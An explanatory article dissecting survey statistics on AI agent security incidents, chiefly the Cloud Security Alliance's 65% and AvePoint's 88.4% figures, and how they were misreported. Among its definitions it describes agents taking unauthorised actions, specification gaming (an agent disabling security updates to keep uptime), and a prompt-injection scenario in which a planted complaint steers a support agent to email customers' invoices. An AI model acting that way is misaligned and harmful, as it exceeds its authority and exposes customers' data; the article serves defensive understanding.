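# The Cloud Security Alliance survey on AI agent security incidents: what the 65% figure means

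## What is a company's own AI agent, and how can it cause a security incident?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools, data and accounts, with little human involvement. Companies use agents to answer customers, resolve IT support tickets, write software and approve purchases. Because an agent acts inside a company's systems, it can leak data, alter records or interrupt services if it makes a mistake or someone misuses it.

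In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey report *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 65% of respondents reported at least one "AI agent-related" incident in the past year. The alliance is a US non-profit that publishes research and runs training on cloud and AI security. Token Security, which commissioned the report, sells software that finds and manages the accounts and keys that other software uses.

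The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* uses the word "cause", but the article text describes incidents "related to the deployment of AI agents". An agent can play a part in an incident without causing it, and telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how agents work.

### Chatbots, scripts and agents

A chatbot runs on a large language model, an AI model trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. It answers questions, and a person decides what to do next. An agent combines the same kind of model with other parts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security counterparts, lists these parts as external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

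In a typical design, the software gives the model a goal and a description of the available tools. The model requests a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a project that excludes simpler arrangements, including a language model working alone and one that only looks up documents before answering.

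Before language models, companies automated work mostly with scripts. A script is a fixed list of instructions, and the same input under the same conditions gives the same result. It sends email only if its author wrote a step for that. An agent is given a goal, and the model works out the steps. The goal can be as loose as "minimise downtime for this server", an example from the Australian guidance. Two identical requests can lead to different actions, both because the model's output involves some chance and because the surrounding data changes. A company can therefore test an agent on a hundred support tickets and still be unsure what it will do with the next one.

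A company's own agent is any agent that runs on the company's behalf or inside its systems, whether or not anyone approved it. It may be a vendor's product, a developer's project, or something an employee set up on a laptop.

### Where an agent gets its power to act

A language model needs a credential to open a customer database. A credential is a password, key or token that lets a person or program into a system, and its permissions determine what the model can do once inside. An account or credential used by software rather than a person is called a non-human identity. Skverer (2025) gives service accounts, API keys and OAuth apps as examples in *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10*. An API key is a string of characters that one program sends to another with each request. An OAuth app is an application that a user has allowed into an account without handing over the password.

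Ideally, each agent would have its own identity, with permissions that match its job. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agents and identity, describes less careful practices. People commonly share their own personal or work passwords with agents. Developers give agents long-lived API keys because that is often the fastest way to get a prototype working, and these keys tend to allow far more access than the prototype needs. Other agents run on an employee's computer under the employee's account, with all of the employee's access. If one of these agents deletes a file, the company may have no good way to show whether the employee or the agent did it.

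The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate gives two examples of excessive access: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The rule is also hard to apply to agents in principle because, as Booth and colleagues point out, a company deploying an agent may be unable to predict what actions it will need to take. An agent with too little access stalls halfway through a job, so companies are tempted to grant too much, and the agent's credentials then allow actions the company never intended.

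### Incident, breach, near miss, scope violation

A security incident is an event that harms or endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) explains that data is confidential when only authorised parties can see it, has integrity when nobody has tampered with it, and is available when the people who need it can access it.

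Official definitions differ on how close to harm an event must come to count as an incident. Under the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), a cybersecurity law, an incident is an event that compromises data or services. An event that could have done so but was prevented or did not materialise is a near miss. American usage is often wider. NIST's glossary entry *Computer Security Incident* includes a definition from federal law under which imminent danger is enough, as is a violation of security or acceptable use policies. The same glossary's entry *cybersecurity incident* also offers a narrow definition that requires an actual impact on the organisation and a need for response and recovery.

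In ordinary security usage, a breach is an incident in which someone gains access to data or systems without authorisation. IEEE's *Data Breach* notes that an attack that only takes a website offline does not qualify. The definition in Open Risk Manual's *Data Breach*, adapted from an international standard, is broader and also covers the accidental loss or alteration of data.

These terms all describe what happened, or nearly happened, to data and systems. A "scope violation", by contrast, is an action by the agent that goes beyond what the company intended or permitted, whether or not it causes harm. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that is supposed to suggest vendors but instead emails a supplier to request a quote. The agent has exceeded its authority, even though no data has leaked and nothing has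 broken.

An invented case illustrates the four terms. An internet provider runs a support agent that is allowed to read customer records and reply to customers by email. The company never intended it to edit records, but whoever set it up copied the permissions of a human support worker, who can. A customer writes that she has moved and would like her old invoices. The agent changes the address on her record, then emails her invoices to a different customer with a similar name.

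The agent's job included reading the record but not changing it, so the change was a scope violation even though the agent's credentials allowed it. Whether it was also an incident depends on the new address and the definition used. If the address is wrong, the record has lost its integrity, and every definition above would probably cover the change, except the narrow one if nobody had to respond. If the address is correct, a European lawyer could argue that nothing was compromised, but a breach of company policy would be enough under the American federal definition. No outsider gained access to anything in either case, so there was no breach in the ordinary sense of the word.

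The email case is clearer. The agent was allowed to reply to customers but not to send one customer's invoices to another, so this too was a scope violation. It was also an incident, because the invoices were no longer confidential, and a breach, because an unauthorised person now has them. Potential access is enough under NIST's definition of *Privacy Breach*, so it would not matter whether the recipient opened the file.

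Now suppose a mail filter had blocked the outgoing message. That would be a near miss under the European directive, but it could still be an incident under the federal definition, because it posed an imminent danger or violated policy. A security manager could therefore honestly report two incidents or none for the week, depending on how the events turned out and which definition the manager had in mind.

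### Four routes to an incident

The simplest way for an agent to cause an incident is to make mistakes unaided, as the support agent did. Instructions in ordinary language leave room for interpretation, and a model that breaks a goal into steps may take some that nobody approved. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the hypothetical example of an agent that changes a cloud system's settings without authorisation while trying to fix an IT fault. The Australian Signals Directorate imagines an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require reboots. This is called specification gaming, where the agent meets the literal goal but defeats its purpose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that small errors can also compound over a long task. All of these incidents can fairly be described as "caused by the agent" if that means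 the nearest cause, since a person still wrote the instruction and granted the access. If the support agent's credential had been read-only, its attempt to change the address would have failed with an error message.

An outsider can also steer the agent. The best-known method is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI system reads so that it follows them. This works because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads together, as text, and does not reliably tell them apart. A fraudster could send the internet provider an ordinary complaint that ends with an instruction to send the last ten customers' invoices to a certain address. The fraudster needs no password, because the agent already has one. Security specialists call this pattern the "confused deputy", in which someone with few privileges gets a trusted program with many privileges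 to act for them.

The manipulator may also be an employee. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both, so it does both, and evidence is lost. In cases like these, the agent performs the harmful act but a person sets it in motion, so "an attack through the agent" is a better description than "caused by the agent". Some specialists reserve the term "AI security incident" for attacks of this general kind. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a compromise that comes about "through AI-specific attack vectors", with prompt injection as the first example. The support agent's misdirected email would fall outside that definition, even though it also exposed the customer's invoices.

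Someone who steals an agent's credentials can use them without involving the agent. An API key does not prove who is using it, so anyone with a copy can make the same requests. According to NIST, such keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. The thief then appears to other systems as a trusted agent, and monitoring tools that look for unusual behaviour may not detect the intrusion for some time. An employee could similarly use the agent's account to read files that their own account cannot open. Such incidents are "agent-related", although the agent did not cause them and may not even have been running. Security teams have dealt with this kind of credential theft and misuse for decades, and deploying an agent creates one more powerful key that can be stolen or misused.

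A shadow agent is one that runs without the knowledge of the security, IT or governance team. The Cloud Security Alliance attributes many of them to low-code tools and to individual teams that deploy agents without central oversight. The direct cause of harm is still an error, a manipulation or a stolen key, but people who don't know about an agent can't narrow its permissions, watch its behaviour or revoke its access when the project ends. The organisation is responsible for that failure, not the agent. A shadow agent that has done no damage is not an incident under the European definition, but it could be one under the American federal definition if company policy forbids unapproved software.

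Real incidents can combine several of these routes. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and then alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action was taken under the agent's identity. Investigators would find excessive permissions, a compromised component and a misused identity, and could reasonably disagree about which one caused the incident. Even in a simpler case, the Cloud Security Alliance observes, a security team may struggle to tell whether an agent is misbehaving or doing what it was configured to do. Someone who answers a survey about such an incident may know little beyond the fact that an agent was involved.

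### Agents that belong to someone else

Criminals also use AI agents, for instance to search for weaknesses in a company's systems and break in, but the 65% figure is about companies' own agents. It comes from a survey on how organisations govern the agents in their own environments, which was not designed to measure attacks by criminals' agents. Those attacks can hit a company that has no agents at all. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI security through the CISO lens* (a CISO is a chief information security officer) also lists "AI-driven attacks" separately from "our own AI infrastructure as targets". If a criminal hijacks a company's support agent, it is still the company's own agent.

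Some outside agents are not run by criminals. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. For the user, this was the agent's own error, much like the support agent's. Somebody else's software had tampered with the gym's bookings, although the case involved neither an attacker nor an agent belonging to the gym.

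## What did the Cloud Security Alliance survey measure?

The 65% figure comes from an online questionnaire, so it reflects what people knew, remembered and chose to report about their employers. According to its press release of 21 April, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) ran the survey in January 2026 and received 418 responses from IT and security professionals at organisations of various sizes and locations. The alliance says that Token Security paid for the project and wrote the questionnaire with the alliance's research analysts, but that only the analysts analysed and interpreted the data.

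Token's stated aim was to learn about the industry's "knowledge, attitudes, and opinions" on autonomous AI agents. Most of the published results fit that aim, since they concern how organisations govern their agents and how confident respondents feel about it. On those topics, a security manager's opinion is much of what one wants to know. Counting incidents is harder, because the manager has to have heard of the incident, place it within the past 12 months and know that an agent played a part in it. Someone at a large company may never hear about an incident in another division, while someone else may count an event that colleagues dismissed as a glitch. The first error lowers the figure and the second raises it, and the published results give no way to estimate either one.

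The survey also counted people, although most accounts of it refer to organisations. In its release, the alliance writes 65% "of respondents" in the subheading but refers to organisations in the first paragraph. The two are interchangeable only if each organisation supplied one respondent, which the alliance does not claim in the release. If three colleagues at one bank filled in the questionnaire, the bank would be counted three times.

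### What counted as an incident, and as an agent

Neither the press release nor the Cloud Security Alliance's web page for the report gives the exact question about incidents or the answer choices. They also don't break the 418 respondents down by country, industry, job or employer size.

The missing question matters because definitions of an incident differ so much. If the questionnaire defined "incident", the 65% depends on that definition. Otherwise, respondents used their own definitions, and the figure mixes strict and loose ones in unknown proportions.

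Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), a blog post of 20 May, describes a webinar with Hillary Baron, who oversees research at the alliance. According to the post, Baron presented the 65% as the share of organisations with at least one security incident "involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow". Christian Simko used the same phrase in Token's August post about the survey. The phrase is oddly specific for marketing copy, and Token co-wrote the questionnaire, so it may well come from the survey question.

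If it does, the question was broader than the headlines suggest. A workflow is a chain of automated steps, and it can run unattended without a language model. A respondent could reasonably have counted a nightly script that copied customer records to the wrong place. Respondents were probably thinking about scripts, too, because they most often found agents they hadn't known about in "internal automation or scripting environments".

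*AI Agent Incidents*, an article promoting the security company Kiteworks' products, says the study defined agents broadly, including coding assistants, customer service copilots and language model applications that look up documents before answering. Neither of the alliance's two public documents contains this definition. If respondents used a similar definition, some of their incidents involved systems that the NIST project on agent identity would not treat as agents.

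It is also unclear whether all 418 respondents worked at organisations that use agents. The three published answers to the question about agents' autonomy add up to 90%. The other 10% may have chosen some other arrangement, answered that they didn't know, or had no agents. If the alliance screened out organisations without agents, the 65% describes organisations that use them, and the rate among all organisations would be lower. If it did not, the rate among organisations that use agents would be somewhat higher than 65%.

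### What the incidents led to

Infosecurity Magazine, which quotes from the full report, lists five kinds of consequence that respondents reported: data exposure (61%), operational disruption (43%), unintended actions in business processes (41%), financial losses (35%) and delays to customer-facing or internal services (31%). These add up to 211%, so respondents could choose more than one.

Respondents could tick boxes for several unrelated incidents, so the percentages don't describe a typical incident. For example, a company's respondent would tick two boxes if its support agent leaked invoices in March and its scheduling agent delayed warehouse work in October. The published results don't include how many incidents each organisation had, how many records those incidents exposed, how much they cost or how long any disruption lasted.

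The categories are also broader than their short names suggest. In Simko's version, the 61% covers "data exposure or mishandling of sensitive data". An agent that saves a payroll file in the wrong internal folder has mishandled it, even if nobody opens the file. The 35% covers "direct or indirect financial costs", and an indirect cost could be the staff time spent cleaning up. The alliance's release calls the same result both "financial losses" and "financial cost", and readers will probably imagine something worse when they read "losses".

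Unintended actions in business processes are similar to scope violations, which can be harmless. A respondent could have counted a harmless one as an incident, and the published figures don't show how many of the 65% had only incidents of this kind.

Nobody chose "no material impact". Simko takes this as proof that the incidents were serious, and insists that the 65% had actual incidents, "not a near miss." The result does count against the idea that many respondents were reporting events that came to nothing. But it is strange, because at least a few of the roughly 272 people who reported an incident would probably have had a trivial one, such as an agent changing a customer's address wrongly and a colleague correcting it within minutes. Respondents may have counted an event as an incident only if it did some damage. Or the list of consequences, which included even a delay to an internal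 service, may have been so broad that nearly any event fitted somewhere. In either case, "material" may mean much less than it does in a company's accounts, where it describes something big enough to affect an investor's decision.

### 61% of what?

The 65% is a share of all respondents. The press release does not specify whether the percentages for consequences are too. After giving the 65%, it continues, "As a result, 61% reported data exposure", which could mean 61% of all respondents or 61% of those who had an incident.

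Salivio (2026), in *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds*, gives the figures as shares of only the respondents who reported incidents. The Paypers, a news site about the payments industry, also counts only organisations that reported incidents. Token's download page for the Cloud Security Alliance report instead states that "61% of incidents" exposed sensitive data or led to its mishandling.

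The two versions that count respondents give different numbers. About 272 of the 418 respondents, or 65%, reported an incident. (Any number from 270 to 273 would round to 65%.) If 61% of these 272 reported data exposure, that is about 166 people, or 40% of the whole sample. If the 61% is a share of the whole sample, that is about 255 people, or 94% of those with an incident.

| Consequence | Published figure | If the base is the 272 with an incident | If the base is all 418 |
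|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | 61% | 166 people, 40% of the sample | 255 people, 94% of those with an incident |
| Operational disruption | 43% | 117 people, 28% of the sample | 180 people, 66% of those with an incident |
| Unintended actions | 41% | 112 people, 27% of the sample | 171 people, 63% of those with an incident |
| Financial cost | 35% | 95 people, 23% of the sample | 146 people, 54% of those with an incident |
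| Service delays | 31% | 84 people, 20% of the sample | 130 people, 48% of those with an incident |

The percentages for each consequence could be shares of the whole sample or only of the respondents who had an incident, and the figures alone don't show which. A figure above 65% would have ruled out the whole sample, because more respondents would have suffered the consequence than had an incident, but the highest is 61%.

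Nobody chose "no material impact" when asked about consequences, so the question probably went only to the 272 respondents who had reported an incident. Had all 418 been asked, many of the other 146 or so would presumably have picked that answer, unless the form also had an option for people with no incident to describe. The percentages also suggest a base of 272. On that base, respondents with an incident named an average of about two of the five consequences. If the percentages were of all 418, that average would be more than three, and 94% of organisations with an incident would have exposed or mishandled data, which would be surprising given how many other things can go wrong with an agent. The best reading is therefore that 40% of the sample reported data exposure or mishandling, though only the full table of results could confirm it.

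To calculate a share of incidents, as in Token's "61% of incidents", the alliance would have had to ask each respondent how many incidents there were and what each one led to. Its published results mention only whether there was "at least one". A share of incidents can differ widely from a share of companies. If one company had nine incidents, one of which exposed data, and another had a single incident that also exposed data, then 100% of the companies suffered data exposure, but only 20% of the incidents exposed data. The figure is most likely just worded loosely on the download page. Kiteworks also gives the 61% once as a share of incidents and once as a share of organisations.

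The slip matters when someone uses the figures to show how common the harm is. Simko first lists the five figures as shares of organisations that had an incident, which agrees with the likely base. A few paragraphs later, he writes that "one in three enterprises" reported financial losses from agent incidents and "six in ten" experienced data exposure, and argues that boards should therefore discuss the subject. If the likely base is correct, fewer than one in four organisations surveyed had financial costs, and four in ten had data exposed or mishandled. These figures are still high, and a board might well want to discuss them, but they are a third lower than the ones in the post.

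Kiteworks makes a different mistake when it concludes that the most common outcome of an ungoverned agent on a corporate network "is that it leaks data". The 61% covers only organisations that had already had an incident. To find the most common outcome, we would also need to know how many agents ran all year without trouble, and the published results don't include that number.

### From "related to" to "caused by"

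The alliance calls the incidents "AI agent-related", which is the loosest and safest description. It covers both an agent's own errors and a thief's use of the agent's key. Token describes the incidents as "involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow". That is slightly narrower in one respect, because using a stolen key hardly involves an agent that wasn't running, but broader in another, because it includes automation without AI.

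Both phrases leave open who or what was to blame, but much of the coverage names the agents as the cause. Under its headline with "cause" in it, Infosecurity Magazine reports that the incidents "occurred because of the use of AI agents". This is defensible in a weak sense, since a company that had never deployed the agent would have had no agent's key to lose. The article then makes a stronger claim by attributing financial losses to "actions by an AI agent", which leaves out whoever stole the key. Kiteworks writes that AI agents operating on corporate networks "caused" the incidents, and that the organisations mainly suffer from models that work correctly but have access to data they should never have received. That may be true of many of them, but the published results don't sort incidents by cause, so they can't show whether most resulted from excessive access, prompt injection or plain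 error.

In one part of its release, the alliance infers causes from the answers, stating that incidents "are driving security priorities" and that organisations are prioritising risk management (29%), monitoring (28%) and permission control (19%) "as a result". Those percentages show what respondents want to work on, but not why. A security team might have put monitoring first because of an auditor's demand or a new law. Finding out whether incidents made a difference would require comparing teams that had incidents with teams that didn't.

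The word "breach" is even further removed from the survey. Infosecurity Magazine uses it in a subheading, "AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Operational Disruption", and it fits some of the cases insofar as data exposure means that outsiders saw the data. In August, a story with a Malayalam headline on the Indian news site Manorama News (2026) applied the word to the whole 65%. Its English summary said that AI agents had brought "cyber security breaches and data leaks" to nearly 65% of "companies worldwide". The summary attributes this to unnamed "studies", but the figure, the period and the subject all match the alliance's survey.

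On the likely base, about 106 of the 272 respondents with an incident, a quarter of the whole sample, did not report data exposure or mishandling. Their organisations had disruptions, unintended actions, costs or delays. The 40% of the sample that reported data exposure or mishandling is the survey's closest figure for breaches, but it includes mishandling that no outsider saw and may omit cases where an outsider got into a system. The survey does not support a claim that 65% of organisations suffered a breach.

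The survey's design also doesn't support the terms "enterprises" and "companies worldwide". In business writing, an enterprise is usually a large company, but the alliance drew its respondents from organisations of various sizes, and "various locations" does not specify how many countries were included. A careful version of the finding would be that 65% of the 418 IT and security professionals who answered an online survey in January 2026 reported at least one incident related to an AI agent at their organisation in the previous 12 months.

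### April or August

The alliance released the report on 20 April 2026 and issued the press release the next day, which is why some articles give 21 April as the publication date. Token later promoted the findings in the spring webinar and in Simko's post, dated 21 August. The post has the same 418 respondents and percentages, so it describes the same survey. Simko calls the report "new" four months after its release, which suggests that Simko wrote the post in the spring and that Token later reissued or updated it.

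The Manorama News story appeared on 20 August, a day before the date on Simko's post. A reader who saw either one that week would naturally have assumed the figure was new.

Respondents answered in January 2026 about the previous 12 months, so the figure covers incidents from about January 2025 to January 2026. A reader who sees "in the last year" in August 2026 will mistakenly think of the period since August 2025, only about five months of which the survey covers. The figure leaves out incidents from the spring and summer of 2026, and some of the incidents it counts were more than a year and a half old by August.

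Companies' use of agents changed a good deal over that time. Token Security wrote in its account of the May webinar that just a year earlier, many organisations would have claimed to have "little or no AI agent presence". That was spring 2025, which falls within the period respondents were describing. If both the remark and the 65% are right, organisations either went from few agents to widespread incidents within months or had more agents than they realised. Respondents looking back in January may also have used "agent" for automation that they would have called something else when it failed.

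Another 65% figure was in the news by September, but it came from a different survey that asked a different question. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on a survey by the research firm EMA about agents that had gone beyond their intended scope.

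## Where does the 88.4% figure come from?

The 88.4% figure comes from AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026*, a report on how organisations use AI and the problems that result, published on 29 June 2026. AvePoint writes that 88.4% of organisations had at least one "security breach due to AI agents" in the past 12 months. The report has no connection with the Cloud Security Alliance's survey. Readers can also confuse the figure with others near 88%, such as the software company ServiceNow's figure for UK firms, which Kelly (2026) reported in October in *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident" in the last year*.

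AvePoint sells software for securing and governing the data that companies keep in cloud services from Microsoft, Google, Salesforce and others. One of its products, AgentPulse, inventories and monitors a company's agents and prompts their owners to renew or delete them. AvePoint argues in the report that organisations need an "AI Agent Management Platform", and in a 3 September blog post about the same results, it presents AgentPulse as the way to get one. The company therefore gains if readers find the incident figures alarming, although it describes the research as independent of any vendor.

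Osterman Research conducted the survey. Its page for the report, *The State of AI 2026* (2026), is labeled "Commissioned by AvePoint". In a separate post, the firm says it ran the survey and "prepared the results for the AvePoint team".

The 750 respondents ranged from managers to top executives, and all had direct responsibility for information management, data security or AI programmes. About a third worked in finance or insurance, a third in healthcare, and a third in government or the wider public sector. None worked in manufacturing, retail or technology companies. The respondents also split roughly into thirds by region (the Americas; Europe, the Middle East and Africa; Asia-Pacific) and by size of organisation, starting at 50 employees. These even splits suggest that Osterman set quotas.

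AvePoint doesn't give the wording of the questions or the dates of the survey. "The past 12 months" probably means a year ending in the first half of 2026. AvePoint also doesn't say whether every respondent's organisation used agents. 21.1% of respondents did not know whether staff were building agents with unapproved tools, so they could hardly have known about every incident involving such agents.

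### Seven kinds of "breach"

The 88.4% figure is the share of respondents who reported at least one of seven kinds of event. The table lists each kind with its share and a shortened label, both taken from AvePoint's September post, and compares it with the ordinary meaning of a breach, which is unauthorised access.

| Kind of event | Share | A breach in the ordinary sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents improperly exposed or retained sensitive data | 50.1% | Yes, if someone unauthorised got the data |
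| Malicious or untrusted input manipulated agents | 49.6% | Only if an outsider gained data or access |
| Agents performed unauthorised actions | 34.1% | Usually not |
| Someone created or misused unauthorised or "shadow" AI identities | 30.1% | Misuse often is, creation alone is not |
| A compromise in the supply chain affected agents | 21.9% | Often, but perhaps of the supplier's systems |
| The organisation lost control of agents or workflows | 20.1% | Usually not |
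| Poor logging of agents' actions hindered an investigation | 7.1% | No |

Data exposure is closest to what most people mean by a breach, but AvePoint's category is wider. It includes data that an agent improperly "retained", and one of the examples is "policy violations". If an internet provider's support agent kept customers' old invoices in its memory for longer than company policy allowed, the provider could report data exposure even though nobody had seen the invoices.

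Manipulation is harder to classify. A security specialist could reasonably call any successful prompt injection a breach, whatever the agent then did, because the attacker has gained use of the agent's access. But AvePoint's examples also include "unverified external data", which doesn't require an attacker. An agent that picks up a wrong price from an outdated website has relied on untrusted input without any break-in.

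Unauthorised actions and loss of control mostly describe scope violations. AvePoint's examples of unauthorised actions are modifying data, executing transactions or changing systems without the required approval. Loss of control covers agents "operating beyond intended scope" or causing processes to fail. Either can do serious damage, and many would be incidents by any definition, but an agent that cancels 500 orders by mistake has not given anyone unauthorised access.

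The logging category covers organisations that were already investigating an incident and found that the agent's records lacked the detail to explain it. Presumably most of the 7.1% also selected another category for that incident, in which case this one adds little to the total.

What counts as a breach depends on the definition. The telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual report on data breaches and counts a breach only when someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. ASIS International (2025), an association of security professionals, quotes that definition and notes that 12,195 of the 22,052 incidents in Verizon's 2025 report, or 55%, were breaches. Under looser definitions, more of the items on the list count as breaches. Potential access is enough under NIST's glossary entry *breach*. Under the international standard that the storage industry association SNIA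 quotes in its dictionary, even an agent that accidentally overwrites customer records has caused a breach. Poor logging does not qualify under any of these definitions.

AvePoint's own press release (2026) uses "agent-related security incident" for the 88.4% figure in the key findings and "security breach" further down. "Incident" fits the list much better, and "agent-related" is again safer than "due to AI agents".

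### Whose 50.1%?

In its September post, AvePoint presents the seven figures as shares of all organisations, but the caption of its chart reads "Percentage of respondents who experienced one or more breaches". That could mean that the 50.1% is a share of the 663 respondents who had a breach, as the same caption did in the previous year's report. If so, only 44% of the full sample had data exposed or retained.

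Arithmetic supports the September post, because each percentage has to correspond to a whole number of people. 30.1% is possible with a base of all 750 respondents, since 226 people make 30.1%. It is not possible with a base of the 663 respondents with a breach, since 199 people make 30.0% and 200 make 30.2%. AvePoint's chart for generative AI, which has the same caption, contains three more percentages that would be impossible with a base of 663. All 15 percentages in the two charts are possible with a base of 750. Unless Osterman weighted the answers or left some respondents out, the shares are of the whole sample.

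About 376 respondents ticked the box for exposure or retention of sensitive data, and 663 ticked at least one box. So about 287 people, or 38% of the sample, count towards the 88.4% without having reported any exposure or retention of sensitive data. Some of them may have had a breach in the ordinary sense, for instance if someone misused an agent's identity to get into a system. Others may have had only an agent that exceeded its instructions. AvePoint doesn't publish the combinations of answers needed to separate these cases.

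### How a checklist adds up

No single kind of event affected much more than half of the organisations, but nearly nine in ten had at least one. A list of separate events tends to produce this result, because each new item can add organisations that had none of the others to the total.

The easiest way to calculate the effect is to follow the organisations that escape. If 50.1% had data exposure, 49.9% did not. Suppose that manipulation was equally common among organisations with and without data exposure. Then 50.4% of those that avoided exposure also avoided manipulation, and 0.499 × 0.504 leaves about 25% with neither. Two items have already brought the total to 75%. Each further item shrinks the remainder again, so that the general formula is one minus the product of (1 − share) over all the items:

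1 − (0.499 × 0.504 × 0.659 × 0.699 × 0.781 × 0.799 × 0.929) ≈ 0.933

On this calculation, about 93% of organisations would report at least one of the seven kinds. The figure would still be high if the top two kinds weren't so common. If each of the seven affected only 20% of organisations, the same calculation would give 79%.

The calculation assumes, almost certainly wrongly, that the kinds of incident are independent, meaning that organisations that had one kind are no more or less likely to have had another. A single poisoned email could make an agent send out payroll data without approval, and the respondent could then tick manipulation, data exposure and unauthorised actions for that one event. Organisations that run hundreds of agents are also more exposed to every kind of incident than those that run two. Both effects concentrate the ticks in fewer organisations, which lowers the share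 that had any incident.

Without the assumption of independence, the seven shares are consistent with any total from 50.1% to 100%. The total would be 50.1% if every organisation with any of the other six problems had also had data exposure. It could reach 100% because the shares add up to 213%, enough for every organisation to have had at least one problem. The 88.4% that AvePoint reports is a little below the 93% for independent events, as one would expect if problems cluster somewhat. The 663 respondents with at least one event ticked an average of 2.4 boxes each.

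Respondents may forget an incident when they answer a general question but remember it when they see a description, so a long checklist can find real events that a shorter question would miss. But the total depends heavily on which incidents are on the list. If AvePoint had asked only about data exposure, its headline figure might have been about 50%.

### The companion figure for generative AI

AvePoint reports separately that 89.5% of organisations had at least one "generative AI-related security breach" in the same period. Generative AI here mostly means assistants and chatbots that produce text or code for a person to use. AvePoint lists eight kinds of event, and the most common affected only 40.1% of organisations.

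The most common kind of incident was an assistant generating content with "integrity risks", such as inaccuracy. The next most common were prompt injection that got past an assistant's guardrails (39.6%), a chatbot exposing data to another chatbot (38.3%), insecure code from a coding assistant (33.6%) and harmful or otherwise concerning advice (30.5%). Fewer respondents reported detecting assistants that the organisation had not approved (20.4%), an assistant leaking sensitive data (18.5%) or an unauthorised party gaining access to their generative AI tools (4.1%).

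Many of these events are even less like an ordinary breach than those on the agent list. Anyone who has used a chatbot for work has probably seen it produce something inaccurate, so it is slightly surprising that 60% of respondents did not report this. The leaks, the exposures between chatbots and the unauthorised access would together cover only 61% of the sample, even if they all happened at different organisations. More than a quarter of the sample therefore counts towards the 89.5% without having reported any of the three.

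The 89.5% and the previous year's 75.1% come from surveys that used different lists of events, though AvePoint compares them and, in its press release, treats the increase as a sign of "systemic governance gaps". The 75.1% comes from AvePoint's *The State of AI* (2025), for which Osterman surveyed 775 people. That survey listed six kinds of event, all involving an outside attacker or an employee stealing data or getting unauthorised access to it. It did not include inaccurate answers, insecure code or unapproved assistants.

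AvePoint's comparison cannot show whether AI-related breaches became more or less common, because the two reports asked different questions. Another comparison of the same reports, with the same flaw, would suggest that breaches became less common. In 2025, 65.8% of the 582 respondents with a breach, or 49% of the whole sample, reported that an outside attacker had breached sensitive employee data. The closest items on the 2026 list were leaks, at 18.5%, and unauthorised access, at 4.1%.

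Some press reports did not distinguish the figure for agents from the figure for generative AI. *Most firms hit by AI security incidents, study finds* (Mitchell, 2026), published on SecurityBrief Asia and its sister site IT Brief New Zealand, reports that 88.4% of organisations had an "AI-related security incident", without specifying that the number concerns agents. The article also quotes Chris Shaw, a sales channel director at AvePoint, as saying that almost nine in ten organisations had "an AI-related breach". As a figure for AI in general, 88.4% would be too low. The same survey found that 89.5% had a breach involving generative AI, so the share with a breach involving either generative AI or agents must be at least that high.

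### Confident organisations with incidents

AvePoint calls another result the most consequential of the year. About 83% of respondents were very or extremely confident that their organisation could prevent unauthorised access to data. Yet 72% of the very confident and 62% of the extremely confident reported an "AI-related unauthorized access incident" in the past year.

This must be a narrower measure than the 88.4%. Respondents in the two confident groups who had an incident make up about 56% of the sample, so the total would reach only 74% even if every less confident respondent had also had one. AvePoint doesn't explain which answers it counted as unauthorised access, and the only similarly worded item on either list is the 4.1% for generative AI tools. On the report's download page, AvePoint gives another version, in which "nearly 9 in 10" of the confident companies "were breached". That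 may refer to breaches of any kind, but a reader will take it to mean that the companies' defences against unauthorised access failed.

AvePoint suggests that confidence "may be functioning as a risk indicator", but this conflicts with its own data, in which the most confident respondents reported fewer incidents than those who were very confident. To show that confidence is associated with higher risk, AvePoint would also need the incident rate among respondents who were not confident, which it doesn't give. If 90% of them had incidents, confidence would be associated with somewhat lower risk.

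Respondents gave their confidence at the time of the survey but described incidents from the previous 12 months. A hospital that discovered in September that an assistant could open patient files, and blocked that access in October, could report both an incident and well-founded confidence the following spring. This may have been common, since AvePoint found that 95.5% of organisations had taken at least one step to address security concerns about agents during the year. Still, most of the confident respondents reported an incident, so a manager's confidence is weak evidence that an organisation has had none.

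## Why do surveys of AI agent incidents give such different figures?

In April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance published two survey reports on AI agents five days apart. The 65% figure comes from the report for Token Security. The other report was for Zenity, a company that sells software for securing and governing agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's press release *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 47% of respondents to the Zenity survey reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year.

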